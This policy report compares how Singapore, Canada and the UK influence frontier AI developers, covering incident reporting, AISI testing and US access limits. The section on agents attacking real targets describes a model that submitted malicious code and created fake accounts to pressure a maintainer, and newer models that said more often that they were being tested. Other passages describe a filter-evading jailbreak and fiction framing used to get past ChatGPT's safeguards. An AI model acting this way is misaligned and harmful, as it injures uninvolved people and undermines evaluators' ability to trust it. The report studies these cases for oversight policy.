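In October 2026 Singapore tried to use its position as host on a more pressing matter, cyberattacks carried out by AI systems. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that several governments held a closed-door meeting with Anthropic and OpenAI during Singapore's annual cybersecurity conference and asked for more openness and faster reports when such attacks happen. Sellitto replied that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. That leaves the timing to Anthropic, whereas the draft Korean notice would set a limit of 24 hours.

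At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October, Prime Minister Wong proposed a pilot in which countries share reports of serious AI incidents. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into failures. Under the plan described in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record, then work out how to exchange the reports securely. They would look for practical problems before considering anything larger.

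The pilot would include near misses, where a system fails but harms nobody, and so would fill a gap in the EU's and California's reporting rules.

Wong's model is incident reporting in aviation. An international convention requires states to investigate accidents and serious incidents in order to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. Pilots and controllers can also report smaller mishaps voluntarily. In the United States they send these reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A person who reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it.

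Wong's proposal resembles the voluntary half of aviation's reporting system. But aviation also has compulsory reports, and a regulator can ground an aircraft if the reports reveal a fault. Countries in the pilot project could share findings about a faulty model, and then could only ask the developer to fix it.

A pilot who reports a near miss knows roughly what happened in the cockpit, but a company whose AI agent deletes the wrong files may see only the result. Finding the cause may depend on an explanation from the developer, which would have no duty to give one. In the July break-ins, Hugging Face could have reported an intrusion, but OpenAI had the records that showed why its models broke in.

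Reports from users would still be useful. If ten hospitals in five countries reported the same failure, the developer would find it hard to blame misuse by one customer. A regulator with formal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, could also use the pattern as a reason to demand documents.

The proposal has not got far. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway said afterwards that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot had been accepted. There is no public sign that the pilot has begun.

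It also has competition. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to share warnings about serious incidents. The OECD is developing an incident-reporting framework, which its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, promoted at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Wong asked countries to build on existing efforts, so the idea could survive as part of one of these, though Singapore would then have a weaker claim to it.

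### Has being a trusted host brought more than anyone could get?

Singapore appears to have gained little in access to models, changes to them or obligations on developers. Anthropic has ruled out priority access, no developer is known to have altered a model because of a Singaporean test, and no Singaporean law requires developers to test their models. Testing in Asian languages, which Microsoft has agreed to work on, is the most likely way for Singapore to get a model changed. South Korea has a binding law, and its institute still has the same opportunity with Korean.

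Singapore's tools and guidance have spread, mostly among governments and companies that use AI. Anyone can download AI Verify, and in 2023 IMDA and the American standards agency NIST published a table matching its checks to NIST's AI risk guidance, so that a company using one could see how much of the other it had covered. The guide to AI governance that Southeast Asian governments adopted in 2024 closely follows Singapore's first framework. Frontier developers have less reason to adopt Singapore's tools because they have better ones.

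The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a revision of its national AI strategy, describes the country as "a credible partner on both AI innovation and governance", and the Consensus is good evidence for that. China has invited Singapore to join the AI cooperation organisation it is setting up, and Singapore is considering the invitation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). American developers also keep opening offices in Singapore. Tran thinks a state in this position can certify AI for rival powers, but so far nobody has asked Singapore to certify a frontier model.

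The same position could also hurt Singapore. Constantin notes that OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and that all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list. American officials who worry about such sales may be slower to trust Singapore with an unreleased model.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that Singapore gets only what companies would give anyone. Anthropic signed much the same document with four governments that have quite different rules, in three cases around the time it opened an office. Singapore also had more to offer than most countries of its size. Koh reports that it ranks second of 121 countries in Claude use relative to population, at nearly six times the expected level. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Neither the heavy use nor GIC's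 large stake brought Singapore early access, though GIC invests for profit and may never have raised testing with Anthropic.

A law might not have given Singapore access to AI companies' models either. Constantin points out that even the EU's AI Office has struggled to get access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos. Singapore's market is much smaller than the EU's, so it probably gave up very little by not legislating.

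I think the host has some influence over agendas and methods, mostly on questions that developers haven't yet settled. One is what access governments should have to models. IMDA's white paper with Microsoft could specify how long before release testers should see a model, whether they can examine its inner workings, and what they may publish, which Constantin describes as unsettled. If Microsoft then gave other governments access to its models on those terms, Singapore would have shaped a practice that no developer had offered it.

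## What influence has Canada had since its AI bill failed?

Canada spent two and a half years trying to pass a general AI law before the bill lapsed in January 2025, whereas Singapore never tried to pass one. The Canadian government has since chosen alternatives to a general law, so Canada is now about as permissive as Singapore but lacks Singapore's long record of guidance and testing tools.

### What would the bill have required?

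The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, monitor their safeguards, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Breaking these rules could have cost up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The percentage is the same as in the EU's AI Act, and the maximum would have been far above South Korea's.

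According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, the bill left the criteria for high-impact systems to later regulations, and critics called it vague and complained that the government had consulted the public too little. The government wrote the bill a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023 it proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems, so members of parliament were by then examining a rather different bill.

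Critics disagreed about who had too much say over Bill C-27. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, says that industry dominated the consultation, that the process excluded civil society and workers, and that this contributed to years of controversy.

The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and kills the government's unfinished bills, so Parliament never voted it down. Mark Carney's government, elected that April, did not reintroduce the bill.

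### What does Canada have instead?

The oldest replacement is a voluntary code for generative AI from September 2023, which the government meant as a stopgap until the act took effect. It became permanent only because the act failed. Signatories promise, among other things, to assess possible harms, red-team their systems and help people recognise AI-generated content. Cohere signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, so the code reached mainly companies that Canada could already influence.

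The second is the "AI for All" strategy of June 2026, which mostly promotes the use of AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 percent by 2034. It treats safety as a way to win over a sceptical public, and reports that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. It plans a certificate for trustworthy AI products and promises to work with frontier companies against cyber threats, but it places no requirements on those companies.

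The strategy also gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute another C$50 million to track risks, do research and evaluate models openly. This doubles the C$50 million the government set aside in 2024, but the strategy offers artists and other creators the same amount for using AI. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), the industry department leads the institute, the National Research Council runs research on government priorities such as cybersecurity, and CIFAR, a research organisation, runs a separate programme.

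The institute's name has caused some confusion. The phrase "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science" comes from the name Schwab and colleagues give for the international network of safety institutes. The strategy and OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry updated in late July, both use the institute's original name.

The Government of Canada presented its new AI safety institute and its AI bill as parts of one plan in *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The bill lapsed two months after the launch. The institute can still study models and advise ministers, but no regulator exists to act on its findings.

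Canada's closest thing to a binding AI rule is Bill C-34, an online safety bill from June 2026. It would require AI chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would judge companies' safety plans and could impose fines of millions of dollars. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the committee studying the bill had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

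The bill covers what a chatbot tells its users. As described, it doesn't require developers to test whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control, so it would be a strict law on a different part of safety than South Korea's Article 32 covers.

### Why did the government give up on a general law?

David Lametti was justice minister when the government introduced the 2022 bill and is now ambassador to the United Nations. In November 2026, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the old bill was "edging more towards the European model". Under the new approach, Canada builds computing capacity that it controls, passes laws against specific harms, and forms coalitions on particular issues.

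Lametti's main reason is Canada's dependence on American technology. Canada does not want to rely on "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, and Lametti calls the gap in computing power between a handful of companies and every government "the real digital divide". The concern is reasonable, and the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026 made it more pressing. But Canada can spend much less than these companies. The council contrasts the C$2 billion that Ottawa committed with the C$13 billion that Meta is putting into one data centre in Alberta.

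Domestic computing capacity also does little to increase Canada's influence over AI safety. It could keep a hospital's AI running if Washington cut off an American model and help the safety institute run its tests, but it gives Canada no say in how OpenAI tests its next model.

Canada might have more influence through coalitions. By September 2026, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked with G7 counterparts about setting up an international body for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In October, Canada renewed its AI security partnership with the UK. Neither the talks nor the partnership commits AI developers to anything yet.

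The Council on Foreign Relations also concludes from the bill's failure that it is hard to write one comprehensive law for a technology that keeps changing. That seems only partly right. The EU had also drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT, but it added a chapter on general-purpose models and passed the law. Much of what went wrong in Canada was avoidable, including the missing definition and the limited consultation.

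### What do the critics say?

Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* is favorable to the strategy but identifies enforcement as its main weakness. It finds no clear oversight authority and no specific means of enforcing the strategy against private companies. It argues that companies may keep voluntary promises while the public is watching, then abandon them as commercial pressure rises.

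The article also argues that Canada can't regulate frontier laboratories because the companies are neither registered nor based there. But the EU's rules apply to American developers that sell in Europe, and the companies answered the AI Office's formal requests. Canada's difficulty is its smaller market, which limits what it can demand, but it could probably still require reports.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives thinks Canada has powers it isn't using. For example, Canada could apply consumer protection law to manipulative chatbots and require audits in government contracts. The Centre also describes a mapping of industry submissions to American trade negotiators, which found 260 complaints by ten technology lobby groups about rules in more than 40 countries, with Canada among the most frequent targets. Most concerned data flows, digital taxes and cloud services rather than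 model safety, but they support Leicht's point that American companies take foreign rules to Washington.

### What did OpenAI change after the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Solomon, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI therefore did not tell the police until after the shooting.

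The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban on 20 February, and Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa (rdnewsNOW's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says*, 2026). After they met on 24 February, the government complained that the company had offered no "substantial new safety measures" (CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly (BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*).

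OpenAI sent its letter two days after the meeting. On 4 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Solomon by video. The table lists the results of both, based on the letter and BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

| Step | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for reporting users to the police | OpenAI, several months before the letter | In use; OpenAI says it would now report the banned account |
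| Direct contact with Canadian police | Ministers' request | Promised in the letter and again by Altman |
| Local helplines for users in distress | OpenAI's letter | Promised, as an expansion of existing practice |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI's letter, after it found a second account belonging to the shooter | Promised |
| Review of conversations flagged earlier | Solomon's request | Solomon says Altman agreed; OpenAI did not confirm it |
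| Report on how OpenAI identifies high-risk users | Call with Altman | Promised; Solomon planned to have the safety institute examine it |

The looser test for calling the police, the change that mattered most for a case like this one, came before the ministers applied pressure. O'Leary's dates suggest it also came before the shooting. The strongest evidence of the ministers' influence is the police contact, which the letter attributes to their request.

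It is harder to tell whether the threat of law mattered. OpenAI came to a meeting empty-handed and made a list of promises two days later, which suggests that some kind of pressure worked. But the company was also facing press coverage of a massacre, and it would probably have promised something even if no minister had mentioned a bill. The threat was at least credible, since the government was already preparing an online harms law. Reuters' *Canadian minister to meet with OpenAI's Altman to discuss safety measures* (2026) shows that Ottawa was still warning of legislation the day after the letter. OpenAI's promises did not stop the government from introducing Bill C-34 in June.

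The ministers had also bargained without important evidence. According to BetaKit, as of early March OpenAI had not shown the government the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, including the chatbot's replies. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and how to get around its safeguards by calling the request fiction. If that is right, the model's answers were as much of a problem as OpenAI's decision not to call the police, but the March promises dealt mostly with the police. A regulator that could demand records might have learned this in time to ask for changes to the model.

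Another weakness of the agreement is that nobody outside the call can check it. Solomon and OpenAI gave different accounts of the review, and Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, understood the minister to want every message flagged in the past year reassessed. The threshold for reporting private conversations to the police also raises a serious privacy question. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a lower mandatory threshold could harm privacy and compared it to asking Google to monitor emails. Just Security praises Canada for governing through public rules that people can challenge, but a minister and a chief executive made this agreement on a video call.

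### Is this the cost of permissiveness or of indecision?

Canada has a better claim than South Korea, Japan or Singapore to have changed what a frontier developer does. That claim rests on just a police contact and some promises about ChatGPT, which Canada obtained only after a mass shooting. No developer is known to have changed how it tests models for dangerous abilities because Canada asked.

Canada's gains in access to AI companies are modest and partly secret. In April, Minister Solomon said the safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Protocols are procedures, and reading them is very different from testing an unreleased model. Solomon also told the Senate of Canada that talks with Anthropic were very productive, but would not say "whether we're in".

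A drawback of permissive law is that it leaves AI developers without binding duties. Japan and Singapore, which settled on their policies early and pursued them steadily, have not imposed any either. Passing Canada's 2022 bill would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. The government had planned at least two years between passage and enforcement, so even if Parliament had approved the bill at the end of 2024, the duties would have begun around the start of 2027.

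Canada's indecision over its AI law probably explains why its voluntary code failed. Developers asked in 2023 to sign a temporary code had good reason to wait for the law that would replace it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported under Japan's Hiroshima framework, which was also voluntary, so they weren't refusing such commitments on principle. The G7's backing did make that framework more attractive, however. The delay also meant that no company had to prepare for Canadian rules, whereas developers did have to prepare for the EU's.

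Bill C-34 could end the permissive period for chatbots, but like the bill that failed, it leaves key issues to future regulations. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises it for deferring dozens of them, and reports that one member of parliament defended this by claiming that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill. Developers may therefore have to wait again to find out what Canada requires of them.

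## What has the UK gained by testing frontier models without a law?

Like Canada, the UK promised an AI law and then let the effort lapse. But it had already built a testing body that frontier developers were willing to work with, so its record is the best evidence of what a middle power can gain through voluntary cooperation.

### How does AISI get to test a model?

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were growing faster than they had expected. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the government's technology department, gave the institute, which was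 never meant to be a regulator, the jobs of testing advanced models, doing safety research and sharing what it learned.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its work still extended beyond human attackers. In a letter to Parliament that year, Kyle warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

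AISI has about 200 staff and £80 million a year. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, contrasted the £80 million with more than £2 trillion of yearly spending on AI worldwide. Much of the £2 trillion presumably pays for chips and data centres, so the ratio exaggerates how outmatched the testers are. A fairer comparison would be with what developers spend on testing, but they don't publish that. The latest Budget set aside £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier models.

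AISI's access to models depends on companies' promises. At Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, and the government later signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies did not reliably keep the Bletchley promise at first. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

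Access had improved a great deal by 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister didn't say how deeply AISI could examine them. Even so, none of the other four governments has publicly named a frontier model that its institute tested before release.

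According to AISI's published accounts of its early work, the developer gives AISI access to a nearly finished model. This sometimes includes a version with weaker safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses every dangerous request. AISI's staff ask the model expert questions, have it carry out tasks as an agent inside a closed computer environment, and try to break its safeguards. They compare the results with those of earlier models and send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. AISI sometimes publishes a summary, without the details that would help an attacker.

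In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The model completed 36 percent of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29 percent for the best earlier model. The public learned the results about four weeks after the model's release.

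### Have the tests changed any models?

AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to the technology department's annual report, cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed.

Two developers have given more detail. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a new type of universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. The jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole type of attack. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in two products' safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI repaired some software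 and retrained some filters, and AISI kept testing as the safeguards improved.

This comes close to a repeated test, which would be the most convincing evidence of influence. It is stronger evidence of change than South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Canada or the EU can offer. However, both accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing responsive, and Anthropic also credited the American testers. Both companies also attack their own models before release and might have found the same flaws themselves.

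AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that safeguards have improved. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Even so, they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is due to its own work, because the developers had several reasons to strengthen these safeguards.

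All of these changes concern safeguards, many of which run outside the model. No developer has publicly delayed a release or removed a dangerous ability from a model because of AISI's findings.

AISI's cybersecurity tests have mostly changed what governments and the public know. Its trends report found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's smaller simulated company network, which had weak defences. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

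On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network in every run they completed, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI said the result supported the "Critical" cyber risk rating that OpenAI had already given both models. Independent confirmation is useful to a government deciding how to protect its hospitals, but AISI's agreement with OpenAI's rating doesn't show that AISI influenced the company.

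### What happened when agents attacked real targets?

During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This was one of the unauthorised actions that AISI recorded that summer. AISI had left the model connected to the internet with its cyber safeguards off. It said no harm resulted.

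AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October. The model didn't attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may not carry over to ordinary use.

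In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That month it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and everyday work. AISI's findings may have contributed to the decision, but the incidents Anthropic found are enough to explain it.

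The July incident also suggests that outside testing can harm people other than the developer. The maintainer of the software project had not agreed to the testing. AISI investigated the incident and published its findings, but no law required it to do either.

### Who else uses AISI's software?

In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models. A tester writes the tasks and the rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs them on whichever model the tester chooses. Two institutes can therefore give the same test to the same model and compare their results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it.

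Inspect's spread is more useful for frontier safety than that of Singapore's AI Verify, because Inspect reaches the people who test the most capable models, while AI Verify mainly serves companies that deploy AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build on this by helping to set requirements for British testing firms. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms.

Inspect standardises how people test models, but each institute still decides which results are unacceptable. Britain can't yet offer other countries a legal standard for that, because it has none.

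### What happened to the promised law?

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urges the government to keep that pledge. Ministers first planned a short bill, which the Guardian reported would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test. AISI does not have the power to require this.

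Ministers delayed the bill in 2025. The Guardian initially reported that they wanted to align with the new Trump administration, and later that they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, didn't include an AI bill, and the drafting lapsed.

Andy Burnham became prime minister that July and abolished the technology department within days (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). The change scattered technology policy across government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The bill had already lapsed by the time of the reorganisation, but the upheaval made a quick revival less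 likely.

The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no need for a law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

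This argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but probably commits no crime. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The photo agency Getty dropped the training claim in its case against the British company Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Most frontier models that British people use come from American companies, so a ban on building one in Britain would not change AISI's position.

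### What do MPs want instead?

Pressure for a law grew after the summer's break-ins. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

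The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest case for a law. It praises AISI but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee asks for a statutory regulator and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also lists ten gaps in British law, and the table compares each with the closest rule that another jurisdiction has adopted.

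| Gap in the UK | Closest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | California defines catastrophic risk by casualties and damage |
| No legal power to get access to a model | The European Commission can demand access |
| No independent check on safety claims | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | California requires risk assessments of internal use |
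| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | The EU's Code requires a report on each model by the time it goes on sale |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The EU and California require reports |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can undo, such as downloadable models | The EU's duties on systemic risk also cover downloadable models |
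| Inadequate liability and compensation | EU product liability law extends to software from December 2026 |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects staff who report serious risks |

Larger jurisdictions have started to close most of these gaps, so developers already do some of what the committee wants. But several of the rules are new or untested.

A regulator could also put AISI's work at risk if developers became more guarded with AISI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation as well as add legal powers. One way to do both would be to give the powers to a separate body and keep AISI as its technical adviser, though developers would still know that anything they showed AISI might reach the regulator.

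Operating without a law has also made AISI harder for Parliament to supervise. In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) said that it had asked for a meeting in July and got no confirmation until September.

### What did AISI tell the prime minister?

On 29 November de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's other director, sent Burnham a letter, which the government published the next day. They wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.

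The letter's main conclusion, which Burnham read to a committee of MPs, is that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. De Zoete and Burnikell write that they believe this, "though remain highly uncertain", and that it could cause significant harm. They also see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

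The Straits Times made a passage from AISI sound stronger than it was by attributing to AISI the statement that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, suggests that Burnham added those words himself after reading the passage aloud.

The letter still prompted the government to act. Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe had found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI wasn't a priority for the incoming team. Burnham has now announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement that the government wants the G20 to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. The principles are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. AISI will publish proposed international standards before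 the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Two of the principles cover incident reporting and independent verification, which the MPs wanted in law. The government asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but did not propose any duties for them. AISI's expertise has therefore given it influence over the British government and perhaps, through the government, over the G20's agenda.

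### Would a British law cost Britain access?

In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on independent testing. He said that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" and that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He argued that American and Chinese companies dominate frontier development, and that Britain needs their models to defend itself against the risks those models create. A day earlier, Metreweli had called for developers to let independent researchers examine models before release, just as aircraft and drug makers must submit to safety checks.

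Reynolds makes a strong case about the most demanding of the MPs' proposals. Britain is a small market, so if its government could block releases or demand early access to models, a developer that objected could sell there later or not at all.

The claim that any British law would put access at risk has much weaker support. No frontier developer has publicly left the EU or South Korea because of safety duties there, though the EU's market is much larger than Britain's and the Korean Act requires little. Developers that already let AISI test their models would give up little if a law required them to keep doing so.

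Britain has lost access to new models even without passing a law. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access 17 days later. A British law probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the companies would have had to choose between the two governments.

Reynolds's best evidence is that AISI had access to Claude Mythos before its release, while the EU's AI Office struggled to get it. The comparison is imperfect because AISI also had more experienced testers and the Commission couldn't yet enforce its rules. Still, it suggests that governments get early access sooner through skill and trust than through law, and that a law should therefore add to the voluntary system instead of replacing it.

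Developers may be less hostile to rules than Reynolds assumes. Burnham told MPs that people in the laboratories, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed. But developers may prefer American or international rules to British ones, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing a particular bill.

The government's alternative is the G20 agreement. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it needs the support of both the United States and China. If either refuses, Britain will have spent another year without a law. According to Business Quarter, the government has kept open the option of acting at home before the talks finish.

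Incident reporting would be the easiest place to start, because the largest developers already have to report serious incidents to California and the EU, and sending the UK a copy would take almost no extra work. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require some of their customers, including hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres, to report a serious cyberattack within 24 hours. If an AI model carried out the attack, its developer would still have no duty to tell AISI.

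## What happened in 2026 when the US government limited foreign access to new models?

In June the US government cut off access to new models for Britain and every other country, even though Britain had not passed the kind of AI law that Reynolds fears would end its access. In September it asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI. The June dispute was mostly about one family of models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The order in which governments obtained Mythos roughly indicates what early access depends on.

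### Who got Mythos first?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company gave it to about 50 organisations instead of selling it to everyone. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase use Mythos to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do. AISI had access so that it could measure how dangerous the model was. Digital Today described AISI as the only institution outside the United States with access.

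Other governments soon asked for Mythos. Global News reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic in April. South Korea's science ministry enquired through its safety institute. The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"* quotes an assemblyman, Lee Haemin, who complained that Britain had gained access through AISI while South Korea had not. Singapore's digital minister told parliament on 5 May that neither the government nor, as far as it knew, any local bank had Mythos. MDDI (2026) explained that officials instead used published evaluations, threat intelligence and talks with AI companies to judge the risk.

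Anthropic did not decide alone who could use Mythos. In late April an unnamed official said that the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 organisations. The official feared that the model might be misused and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing service for federal agencies (The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*).

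Japan's request went through the US Treasury. On 12 May the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, and officials of the country's three largest banks. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026), Katayama later said Bessent had told her that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get Mythos, a private company's product, within two weeks. On 29 May the banks were still hoping for Mythos, though they expected a similar OpenAI model soon, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI's New AI Model* (2026). It is unclear when they first used Mythos.

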